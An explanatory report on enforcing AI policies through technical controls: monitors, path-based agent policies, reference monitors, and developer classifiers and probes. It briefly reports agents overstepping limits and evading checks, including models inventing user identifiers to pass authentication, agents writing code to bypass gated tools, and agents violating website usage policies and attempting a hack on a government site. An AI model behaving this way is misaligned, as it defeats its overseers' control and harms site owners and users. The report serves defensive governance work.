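# From AI policy to technical control: what can be enforced on deployed AI systems, and what may come next

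## What AI policies and controls are, and who can apply them

AI governance is the set of rules, procedures and mechanisms that companies and governments use to direct how AI systems behave and how people use them. Much of it consists of documents such as usage policies, statements of principle, risk frameworks, contracts and laws. A document can set out what an AI system may do, but a person or a mechanism has to stop the system from doing what it may not. Enforcement has mattered more since companies moved from chatbots, which produce text, to systems that send emails, edit files and run programs with little supervision.

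### The parts of a deployed system

An AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) used to compute a text response to the text it receives. The developer is the company that trains the model by adjusting these numbers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or products, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on it.

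The deployer usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's message. The deployer might use it to tell the model to answer only questions about accounts and never to reveal another customer's details. The model processes these instructions as more text, so they strongly influence its output but can't force it to comply. Although a rule in a system prompt looks like a technical measure, it works more like a policy that the model usually follows.

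An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. The model at its core cannot open a file or send an email itself, so it produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies details such as the message to send and the address. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and returns the result as text, and the model then produces the next call. Mushahwar and Wagner (2026) write in *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, a paper from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, that agents work this way to retrieve internal data, start transactions and deal with outside systems, often at speed and with nobody watching.

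Other software can inspect the call between the request and its execution, and can refuse it. An enforcement point is a place like this, where a check happens before an action takes effect.

### One rule in three forms

A policy is a written rule or commitment about what an AI system or its users may do. For example, a company's staff handbook may say that customer data must not leave the company. Employees then know what the company expects, and managers have grounds to discipline anyone who breaks the rule. But the written rule alone does not stop an AI agent from attaching a customer spreadsheet to a request for an outside translation service.

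The same rule can become an organisational control, a procedure that people carry out. For example, before anyone connects an AI tool to the customer database, a privacy officer reviews where the tool sends its data and signs a form. This would probably have caught the translation service, provided the officer did the review, understood the tool, and was told when a colleague added a new connection six months later.

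The rule can be enforced with a technical control, a mechanism in software or hardware that prevents, detects, limits or reverses an action. In this case, the control blocks the action. Many companies already own software that can do this, called data loss prevention (DLP). Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* explains that such programs identify sensitive data by predefined rules, then monitor how people use, send and store it. A DLP program placed between the agent and the internet scans each outgoing request and drops it if it finds a column of account numbers or a "customer data" label, so enforcement doesn't depend on anyone remembering the rule. But the program stops only what its rules describe, and some policies cannot be written as such rules at all.

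These distinctions come from information security and predate current AI systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides *security controls* into management, operational and technical controls. *Technical controls* are safeguards that the system itself carries out through its hardware, software or firmware. The main international catalogue of controls, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), uses "control" more loosely, for any measure that maintains or modifies risk. This includes policies, though the catalogue notes that a security policy on its own can only maintain risk, while compliance with it can modify risk. The narrower usage is more helpful for AI systems because it separates a rule from whatever produces compliance with it.

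### Before, during and after

Security practitioners also sort controls by when they act. Schellman, a firm that audits security programmes, explains that in the ISO standard a preventive control acts before a threat occurs, a detective control when it occurs, and a corrective control afterwards. The block on the outgoing spreadsheet is preventive. An alert that an agent has just sent four thousand records to an unfamiliar address is detective. Cancelling the agent's credentials and getting the recipient to delete the file is corrective. People as well as software can apply all three kinds of control. For example, the privacy officer's sign-off is preventive, and a weekly reading of agent transcripts is detective.

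A case at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, had elements of all three. In the summer of 2025, its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, reportedly uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. According to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*, the agency had a preventive rule against employees using ChatGPT but had granted Gottumukkala an exception. Automated security tools detected the uploads and issued several warnings, and the Department of Homeland Security opened a review of possible harm.

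Correction was harder because the copies were on another company's servers, so CISA could not delete them itself. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask, among other things, whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. Corrective controls for data, in particular, tend to depend on the goodwill of whoever now holds the copy, so protecting data relies mostly on prevention.

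A preventive control can also fail while switched on. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and customers can label emails as confidential and set a DLP rule to protect them. From 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was summarising such emails anyway (Petri, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*). Microsoft acknowledged that it did so "even though these email messages have a sensitivity label applied", and began rolling out a fix in early February. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, also reported that the policies were in place at the time. Proof that a control has been configured is therefore weak evidence that it works. The ISO definition also notes that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

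The Copilot failure did not depend on whether the model had good values. Alignment research tries to give models aims and dispositions that people would endorse, while controls address what a system can do, whatever its dispositions. The two interact, because a well-behaved model attempts fewer things that need blocking. But a model with good values can still send the wrong file if a deployer connected it to the wrong folder. Giving a model no tool for sending files limits the damage it can do, even if it behaves badly.

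### Who can see and change what

No single party controls all of a deployed system. Control is usually divided as follows, though this varies a good deal by contract and product.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and parameters; traffic through its own service, within the limits of its contracts | The model, the filters around it, which accounts may use it |
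| Cloud host (the company whose computers run the system) | Accounts, computing use, network connections | Whether the machines run and which networks they can reach |
| Deployer | Its users' conversations; the agent's tool calls and their results | System prompt, tools, permissions, approval steps, logging |
| User | The conversation and whatever actions the product displays | What to type or upload; whether to approve or stop an action, where the product offers the choice |
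| State | What companies report and what it can compel them to hand over | Legal duties, penalties, and the terms of its own purchases and use |

The deployer is best placed to enforce a rule like the one about customer data, because it knows which records belong to customers and which connections lead outside. The developer sees the text passing through the model but has no list of the bank's clients. However, the deployer relies on parts that other companies can change. Mushahwar and Wagner point out that when a vendor updates a model, behaviour can change at once in every application built on it, without notice to the organisations that depend on it. A bank's assistant may therefore behave differently from the version the bank tested.

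Vendors also decide how far a deployer's own controls reach. In February 2026 Microsoft announced, in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), that customers' existing rules against Copilot processing labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files would extend to every storage location, including local devices. Customers did not need to change their policies. This was an improvement, but the reach of their rules depended on a Microsoft software release.

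A developer's control over a model depends on how it distributes the model. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's service, the developer can add a filter or close an account within hours. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer can't add filters or cut off access to copies already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy can remove its filters or retrain it, and a cloud host may be the only other company that can shut the system off.

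States act mostly through the other parties. A legislature can forbid a practice, and a regulator can fine a company for it afterwards, but neither normally has an enforcement point inside the system. Even inside government, oversight can be slow. To learn the facts of the CISA uploads, Grassley sent eight questions with a two-week deadline. A state has more direct control when it deploys the system itself, as with CISA, and can decide which tools its staff may open.

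One organisation often fills several of these roles. Microsoft develops models, rents out computing power, and sells both Copilot and the DLP software meant to restrict it. When such a company says that a control is in place, it helps to know which role it is speaking in and who else could check the claim.

### From principles to "enforceable technical controls"

AI governance began with documents, partly because there was not yet much to control. Google published AI principles in 2018, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own in 2019. Next came risk frameworks, which guide organisations in identifying and managing hazards. NIST released a voluntary one in January 2023. That July, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and sixteen signed a further set around the Seoul summit in May 2024. Binding laws now exist alongside these documents.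 Governance programmes inside companies began similarly, usually with principles, policies, ethics statements and committee charters, according to the newsletter AI Equilibrium.

Written policies had some effect on how chatbots were used, because a person read each answer and decided what to do with it, and that person could follow a policy. An agent makes tool calls one after another without a person reading each output first, so it may have already sent an email, for example, by the time anyone consults the policy.

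A website's terms of use are a policy that the owner can publish, but the owner needs a control such as a login, a rate limit or a block to make an agent follow them. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that its agents had interacted with those sites in unexpected ways. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing how its agents had used the internet during its own training and evaluation, not in a customer's product. The agents had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to its non-public data. The research lab Transluce then found more activity on federal and state sites, not all of it clearly OpenAI's, with models "sometimes violating explicit usage policies". It also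 found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education site, which failed.

In 2026, technology companies and analysts called for AI policies to be enforced through technical controls. Gartner, a research and advisory firm that many corporate technology buyers follow, wrote in *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* that organisations must move "from policy‑based governance to enforceable technical controls". It argued that policies, training and periodic oversight establish intent but do not ensure that systems behave as expected in real time. In August, Microsoft set out an architecture of nine governance domains and four functions (policy, control, visibility and proof), according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026). The same month, Nadir Izrael, a co-founder of the security company Armis,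 made a similar case in TechRadar's *AI needs rules and rails*, arguing that motorways rely on crash barriers as well as on drivers who know the Highway Code.

All of them sell something that the advice would lead a reader to buy. Gartner sells research and runs conferences, and in June it published a product comparison for its clients, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026). Microsoft sells cloud and security software, and its *Responsible AI in 2026* promotes the company's tools for placing runtime controls in an agent's workflow. Lowenstein Sandler, whose lawyers made the same call in March, advises companies on such matters. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast $492 million of spending on AI governance in 2026.

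That is a reason to judge the two parts of the claim separately. The first, that a document does not restrain software, does not depend on a vendor's word, and the ISO standard included essentially the same point in 2022. The second, that organisations should therefore buy a governance platform, has weaker evidence behind it. In Gartner's own survey of 360 organisations, those with such platforms were 3.4 times more likely to govern AI highly effectively. But organisations that buy a platform probably cared more about governance to begin with, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that concern from the effect of the platform.

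There is also some doubt about whether the platforms enforce anything. Gartner describes them as designed to "define, approve and enforce" policies, and its comparison includes Credo AI, IBM and Monitaur. Mushahwar and Wagner were reviewing tools from the same three vendors in March, and their provisional view was that products in this category mainly document decisions. At a legal technology fair, they asked an exhibitor with "Responsible AI" branding how its platform enforced the data-handling policies it advertised, and the representative showed them a read-only PDF of an ethics charter and a static log of user logins. As a cheaper starting point than a platform, they advise organisations to list every AI tool in use and the data it touches, even in a spreadsheet, and to check what the security software they already license can do.

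Technical controls also cannot replace the rest. The ISO/IEC standard warns that technology alone achieves only limited security and needs management and organisational processes to support it. Someone has to decide what counts as customer data, who may grant an exception, and who responds to alerts overnight. Vasu Jakkal, a Microsoft security executive, similarly argues in Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) that governance sets ownership and policy, security enforces the controls, and neither succeeds alone.

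The controls also have to suit the agent. Gartner (2026) warned in May against applying the same controls to every agent, and proposed levels of autonomy, starting with agents that can only read defined data sources. An agent that moves money can do harm if it has only the restrictions designed for a read-only assistant, but the restrictions designed for that agent will slow the assistant down and push staff to build their own tools in secret.

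## Which rules a machine can enforce

Companies that want AI policies turned into technical controls rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Instructions alone do not prevent violations.
2. People can state the rules that matter precisely enough for a machine to apply them.
3. An agent cannot avoid the mechanism that does the checking.

The evidence on instructions is strong. A machine can enforce most rules for narrow business tasks, but not some that people care about a great deal, such as rules against unfairness or harm. Whether an agent can avoid the check depends on how the deployer builds the system, especially on whether the agent can run its own code.

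### Instructions lower the rate of violations

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents with written policies in their system prompts: an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. In 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the task and the model, the agent broke a rule that ordinary code could have checked. The 78% figure came from tests in which simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, but the in-car assistant broke a rule in 21% of runs on routine requests.

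Models are getting better at following instructions, but they still don't follow them every time. In the airline tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of runs and the later GPT-5 in 20%, and the models that have replaced them probably do better still. Even an agent that breaks a rule only once in a thousand requests will break it ten times a day if it handles 10,000 requests a day. A company might tolerate that for a rule about tone, but not for one about patient records.

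A better model also can't apply a rule to facts it doesn't have. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names, but one is a headcount plan that the personnel department has put there temporarily and that the engineer isn't allowed to see. Across 300 risky cases of this sort, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the organisation's policy in 286. When Wu and Gong added the organisation's general rules to the prompt, violations fell to 122, though the rate ranged from 25% to 85% across models. The original prompt had told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably led to more violations. Even so, the models could not have learned which file was restricted from any wording of the rules.

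Compliance can also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own device. Adding a single correct earlier decision to the model's context made every model less compliant. In the worst case, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. A mitigation raised that share to 100%, but only after the weakness had been found.

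### What a monitor can decide

The alternative is to check each proposed action at an enforcement point outside the model. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on AI agents for industrial maintenance, describes this as the dominant defence for agents now. The check applies a deterministic policy, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

Computer scientists worked out the limits of such mechanisms long before anyone built an AI agent on a language model. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered in 2000 any monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program when its next step would break the policy. The monitor knows what the program has done and what it is about to do. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different data. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

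- It judges each run by itself. In symbols, a set of runs R satisfies the policy exactly when some test p(r) is true of every run r in R.
- No later step can make up for a violation. If p is false of the steps so far, it stays false however the run continues.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Such a policy requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, a monitor needs only one bit of memory to track which of two states it is in. It starts in the state "no file read", in which it allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the state "file read", in which it allows everything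 except sending. If the program tries to send a message in that state, the monitor halts it.

Some familiar policies do not meet the conditions for enforcement, such as the rule that a seller must deliver after a customer pays. A monitor can block everything else the seller tries to do after payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver. A seller who does nothing has not yet broken the rule, because delivery might still come.

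A monitor cannot enforce rules about information flow exactly, for another reason. Whether an email gives away a secret depends partly on what it would have said if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as "no email after reading", which also blocks some harmless emails. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) extends the point to rules about purpose, such as using a customer's address only for delivery.

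Agents make enforcement harder because their actions carry data and often can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to a gate that must decide whether to allow each tool call before it runs. Its example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. The gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total, and it can enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access" with a single flag. But to enforce a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, it must rely on a fallible judge, such as another model, to decide whether a text contains personal information.

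Ray also proves that no such gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't recall a payment once it has gone out, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks cases where a confirmation would have followed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would enforce the rule. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that does something similar with changes to files and other stored data, keeping them in a staging area and checking them before making them final. Holding back an action does not work for a message that the agent needs answered before it can continue, because the recipient can't answer a message they haven't received.

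### Policies that take the path into account

The permission systems that most companies run enforce much less than Schneider's result allows. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a framework that shows what these systems leave out. They treat each policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner; P is the execution path, the steps the agent has taken so far on the task; s is the proposed next action; and Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which other agents have accessed which data. The output is the probability that s would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce any decision.

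A prompt changes which actions the model is likely to propose, but it does not evaluate the proposed action, so it is not a function of this kind. If an instruction cuts the share of tasks in which an agent proposes a forbidden email from 5% to 0.5%, the email still goes out in the remaining 0.5%.

Ordinary access control is a very simple function of this kind. It returns 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 otherwise, regardless of how the organisation issued the permission. It usually ignores the path, the content of the action and the state of the organisation. An agent with permission to read a database and send email can therefore email the database to a stranger.

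When several policies apply, the framework combines their outputs into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The organisation then sets thresholds. The system allows an action with a low score, "steers" one with a middling score, for instance by pausing to ask a person, and blocks one with a high score, ending the task. The stated aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all the organisation's agents while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit.

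Kaptein and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine based on this design. The scores in that product express how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violation rates.

The combining formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.07 produce a combined score of 0.52, but if all ten scores reflect the same sensitive file, the true probability could be close to 0.07.

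This matters less than it might, because six of the eight example policies return only 0 or 1. In practice, the framework is close to Schneider's monitors, except that its memory covers all of an organisation's agents instead of one program.

### An example with deal files

Suppose an agent in a bank's advisory team is allowed to read deal files and send email. The bank labels its documents from 0 (public) to 3 (restricted) and uses two of the policies Kaptein and colleagues describe.

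When the agent proposes to send something outside the bank, the exfiltration policy returns the highest label the agent has read during the task, divided by the highest possible label. It returns 0 for anything sent internally. Banks also use information barriers to keep people who know about pending deals apart from people who trade shares. The information-barrier policy returns 1 if the agent has read data from one side of a barrier and proposes to involve the other side.

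| What the agent has read | Who would receive the email | Access control | Path-based policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public filings (0) | An outside client | Allow | 0 ÷ 3 = 0, so pass |
| Restricted deal file (3) | An outside client | Allow | 3 ÷ 3 = 1, so block |
| Restricted deal file (3) | A colleague on the deal | Allow | 0 from both, so pass |
| Restricted deal file (3) | A colleague on the trading desk | Allow | 1 from the barrier policy, so block |

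Access control produces the same result in every case because the agent holds both permissions throughout. The path-based policies distinguish the cases even if the email is worded identically in each.

The policies also block some harmless actions. Once the agent has read the restricted file, it can't email a caterer to order lunch for the deal meeting, because the score depends on what the agent has read and not on what the email reveals. Schneider's result gives reason to expect this over-strict blocking. The policies also depend on correct labels. If someone saves the deal file with a public label, the score is 0 and the email goes out, much as happened with the headcount plan in Wu and Gong's onboarding folder.

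Wu and Gong built a working system of this type, called Sentinel. It keeps a map of an organisation's contacts, documents and labels, tries each proposed action on a copy of the map, and checks the result against seven conditions. In one test, an agent read a partner overview and a confidential quarterly report, then tried to email a combined summary to a contact at another company. Sentinel blocked the email because the agent had read the quarterly report in the same session.

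Across all test runs, Sentinel was right 93.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter that looked only at visible text. It still missed 37 of 304 violations, even though Wu and Gong gave it complete and correct labels for their test organisation. A real company with gaps in its records should expect worse results.

### How much of a policy can become code

Hong and colleagues went through the rulebooks for their three agents sentence by sentence and found 126 rules about the agents' behaviour. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%), most with only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

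Only five of the 93 needed a check on the order of earlier steps or on where data had come from. This seems at odds with the emphasis Kaptein and colleagues place on paths. The number is probably low because these agents had few tools and little chance to combine them harmfully. The path matters more when one agent can both read secrets and write to outsiders.

With the checks, the in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. The other agents improved too, although some of those gains were small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest the agents improved because a refused action returns an error message, which lets the agent try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports higher task success from small checks in code, because they stopped agents from making wrong changes that ruined the rest of the task.

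The 74% figure needs some caution. A language model wrote the medical rulebook, the agents had narrow jobs, and the figure counts every rule equally, regardless of how much harm it prevents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent safety and security and found that only seven stated rules that anyone could verify. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", and 49 gave no rules.

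### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Engineers write enforceable rules in a policy language, a notation that software can evaluate. Two common ones, Rego and Cedar, are mainly used to decide whether a user or agent may perform a particular action on a resource. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that organisations need more than that. Their language draws on deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, and has four kinds of rule.

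| Kind of rule | Example | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Any agent may read public documents | Allow these reads and refuse whatever no rule permits |
| Prohibition | A payments agent may not make a high-value payment without treasury approval | Refuse the payment |
| Obligation | After such a payment, the agent must file a report with the US financial-crimes regulator within 15 days | Record the duty, track the deadline and raise an alarm |
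| Dispensation | The agent need not file if the customer is legally exempt | Cancel the duty |

Obligations are hard for a machine to enforce. Joshi and colleagues' system always registers the duty to file a report when it permits the payment, but it can only monitor whether the agent then files it. Schneider's analysis explains why. A monitor enforces a rule by stopping whatever would break it, and it cannot stop a deadline from passing. This is true even though the rule counts as a safety property, since the deadline makes a breach visible after a finite time, on the sixteenth day.

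An organisation can often make a duty enforceable by turning it into a condition for some action, which the software can refuse until the condition is met. "Notify the security chief after installing software" becomes "no installation until the security chief has been notified", and a payments agent with an overdue report can make no further payments. This method causes delay, and it fails when the duty can only be carried out afterwards and no later action depends on it.

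Joshi and colleagues' language also lets an organisation state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. For example, a permission for agents that carry a waiver from the compliance office can override a ban on exporting regulated data. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission. Their language can also apply a rule to a whole class of things, so a ban on reading health information covers a new type of medical record as soon as someone classifies it as health information. However, Joshi and colleagues are comparing other languages with their own, and they acknowledge that a Rego author can write a separate rule to check whether a duty was met. Their prototype reaches a decision in under 10 milliseconds, but it only simulates credential checks.

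Richer policy languages are harder to use and to analyse. Joshi and colleagues say that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, which few teams have. *Trident* (2026) describes a system where a separate language model writes the policy for each task. That model receives the user's request, a set of standing rules and the list of tools, but never the documents or web pages that might contain an attacker's instructions. A deterministic monitor then applies the policy.

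This protects the policy from tampering, but the model can still leave something out. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core has machine-checked proofs, and acknowledges that even this monitor can't enforce a rule missing from the policy.

### Fairness, proportionality and harm

The rules that Hong and colleagues could not turn into code governed tone, forbade making things up, required following a set procedure, or called for common sense. Under one airline rule, the agent could not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Code could enforce a version that unlocks compensation only when the customer types the exact word "compensation". That version is precise, but it doesn't do quite what the airline wanted, because a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing.

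Words such as "harm" and "fair" are harder still, partly because people disagree about what they require. In one benchmark that Hong and colleagues examined, one task required the agent to refuse a question about a sales lead on privacy grounds, while another required it to answer an almost identical question, so no program or person could satisfy both.

Governance-as-code is an attempt to deal with vague standards by turning written requirements into automated tests. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) translated the technical articles of the EU's AI Act into 43 checks written in Rego. To check for one form of the "possible biases" mentioned in the Act, they use eight measurable quantities, which they test by changing the demographic details in a query and comparing the answers.

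The comparison avoids one of Schneider's limits. A monitor watching one loan decision can't determine how the same applicant would have fared as a member of another group, but a tester can run both versions. This evaluates the system as a whole, but it can't block an individual unfair decision as it happens.

On two companies' systems, the checks reproduced all 12 findings of a manual audit in 18 hours of work instead of 72. But someone still had to choose the eight quantities and the passing scores, and a system can pass every check and still be unfair in a way nobody measured. Paul and Nandy respond that critics at least have something definite to dispute when a number is recorded.

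Proportionality is harder for a machine to enforce, because it means weighing a step against its purpose in a particular case. A bank can limit its debt-collection agent to three reminders a month, but counting reminders won't show that a third is too many for a customer whose husband died last week.

A deployer can ask another model to judge such cases, but the judge will make errors. Ray shows that the information available to a judge sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions for each rate of missed violations, and that combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it.

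The usual reply is that the machine can send hard cases to a person. All three systems already described can do this. Sentinel returns "clarify" when its records are incomplete, Kaptein and colleagues' framework can pause a task for approval, and *Trident*'s monitor refers requests outside the task's policy to the user.

Sending hard cases to a person works only if the machine can recognise which cases are hard. It can do so when they share some formal feature. For example, a monitor can fully enforce the rule "No loan refusal without a named officer's approval", and the officer can then consider whether the refusal is fair. But the machine will miss a case if only someone who understood the situation would see a problem, as with the request to share the onboarding folder, which looked routine. A deployer could send every action to a person instead, but reviewers could not keep up with the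 volume.

### Whether an agent can get round the check

All of this depends on the check taking place. The standard account of what that requires is Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It describes a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

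Anderson's example of failure was the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it was far too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. NIST's catalogue of security controls still includes the reference monitor in almost the same words, but NIST leaves it out of all its baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for systems at different levels of risk (CSF Tools, *AC-25*).

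For agents, the hardest requirement to meet is that the check runs every time. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine but could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can proceed without passing through the engine. Only enforced compliance guarantees that every action is checked. In Kyvvu's product, agents call the engine before each step, so the guarantee holds only if the software around the agent makes that call unavoidable.

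An agent that can write and run code may be able to act without using the tools a deployer has put checks on. For example, it can write a short program that sends email without the email tool. As Schneider pointed out, the rule against sending after reading works only if its author has found every way to send a message. *Tether* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that type commands into a terminal, where a command's text may not reveal what it will do. Tether runs the command on a copy of the files, monitors its requests to the operating system and the network, and determines whether it is reading, copying or uploading.

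An agent can also get past a check by giving it false information. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models have made up user identifiers to get past authentication, and have found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one. The ticket check in Hong and colleagues' airline tests may have this weakness, because it compares the ticket's owner with a customer number that the agent supplies. Taking the customer's identity from the login would be safer. Hong and colleagues report no violations with the checks switched on, but the checks also define what counts as a violation, so this result was guaranteed.

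Anderson requires that people can test the mechanism completely, which favours short, deterministic checks. A language model acting as judge can't meet that requirement, however well it scores. *Tether* and *Agenra* go further than testing and prove properties of their policy code.

Even a separate enforcement layer can miss unsafe behaviour once an action is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a simulated robot in 1,000 trials. The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but when conditions changed during a task, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer.

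Kaptein and colleagues accept that their framework can't close the gap for agents that run code. For high-risk uses, they advise removing that ability or confining it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

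## Refusals, content filters and limits on who may use a model

The deployer handles most checks on an agent's tool calls. The developer's controls are closer to the model and work mainly on text, meaning users' requests and the model's replies. The developer also decides who may use the model, a question that became more contested in 2026 as models got better at finding software flaws and at laboratory biology.

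### How a request passes through the developer's controls

The first control is refusal training, which takes place before anyone uses the model. The developer collects requests the model should decline, pairs them with suitable refusals, and adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to refuse such requests. A further stage usually rewards the model for refusing these requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. Refusal training makes the model strongly inclined to refuse, but it does not check answers before they are sent, and some users work hard to get around it. Security researchers call a technique that gets past a model's safeguards a jailbreak.

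Developers therefore put other software around the model. Suppose a toxicologist asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, how a compound in snake venom lowers blood pressure. Her question goes through roughly these steps:

1. The service checks her account. It turns away banned accounts and looks up which version of the model this one may use.
2. The service places the deployer's system prompt, if there is one, in front of her question.
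3. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed, reads the question.
4. The model begins to answer, or declines because of its training.
5. A classifier keeps reading as the answer appears and can stop it partway.
6. If a classifier fires, the service passes the question to a less capable model and notifies the user.
7. The service keeps a record for a time, and the developer looks through such records for patterns of misuse and can ban the account.

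The toxicologist would probably get her answer from the less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 still passes requests in toxicology, virology and molecular design to that model. Her question may be innocent, since scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. But a poisoner could type the same question, and the classifier's decision is based only on the text.

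The account check and the classifiers are enforcement points, because each can stop a request or an answer. The system prompt and the refusal training only change what the model is likely to write. A ban comes after the misuse, and it works only if the developer recognises the person when they return under a new name. *AISN #76*, a July 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If the accusation is right, the account checks let those exchanges through.

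### What classifiers catch and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes its first design. The developer writes a list of rules, called a constitution, about which content to allow and which to block. This constitution is separate from the one meant to shape Claude's conduct. A language model then generates example conversations from the rules, and the developer trains the classifiers on them. To change what the filter blocks, the developer rewrites the rules and retrains the classifiers.

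The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Its main weakness was that the second classifier received only the answer, and some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. This caught more but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, the checks were split into two stages, in which a lightweight classifier reads everything and a better one reads only what the first flags. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

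The final version makes the first stage cheaper still by reusing work the protected model has already done. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token (a word or piece of a word). A *linear probe* multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. A higher score z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. On Google's Gemma 3 27B model, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

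Training the probe takes some care. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, and a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set off the alarm, and then give each position t in the text a weight in training:

weight at t = exp(zₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

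Positions with high scores contribute most to the penalty, so the probe is hardly penalized for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer, but is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm.

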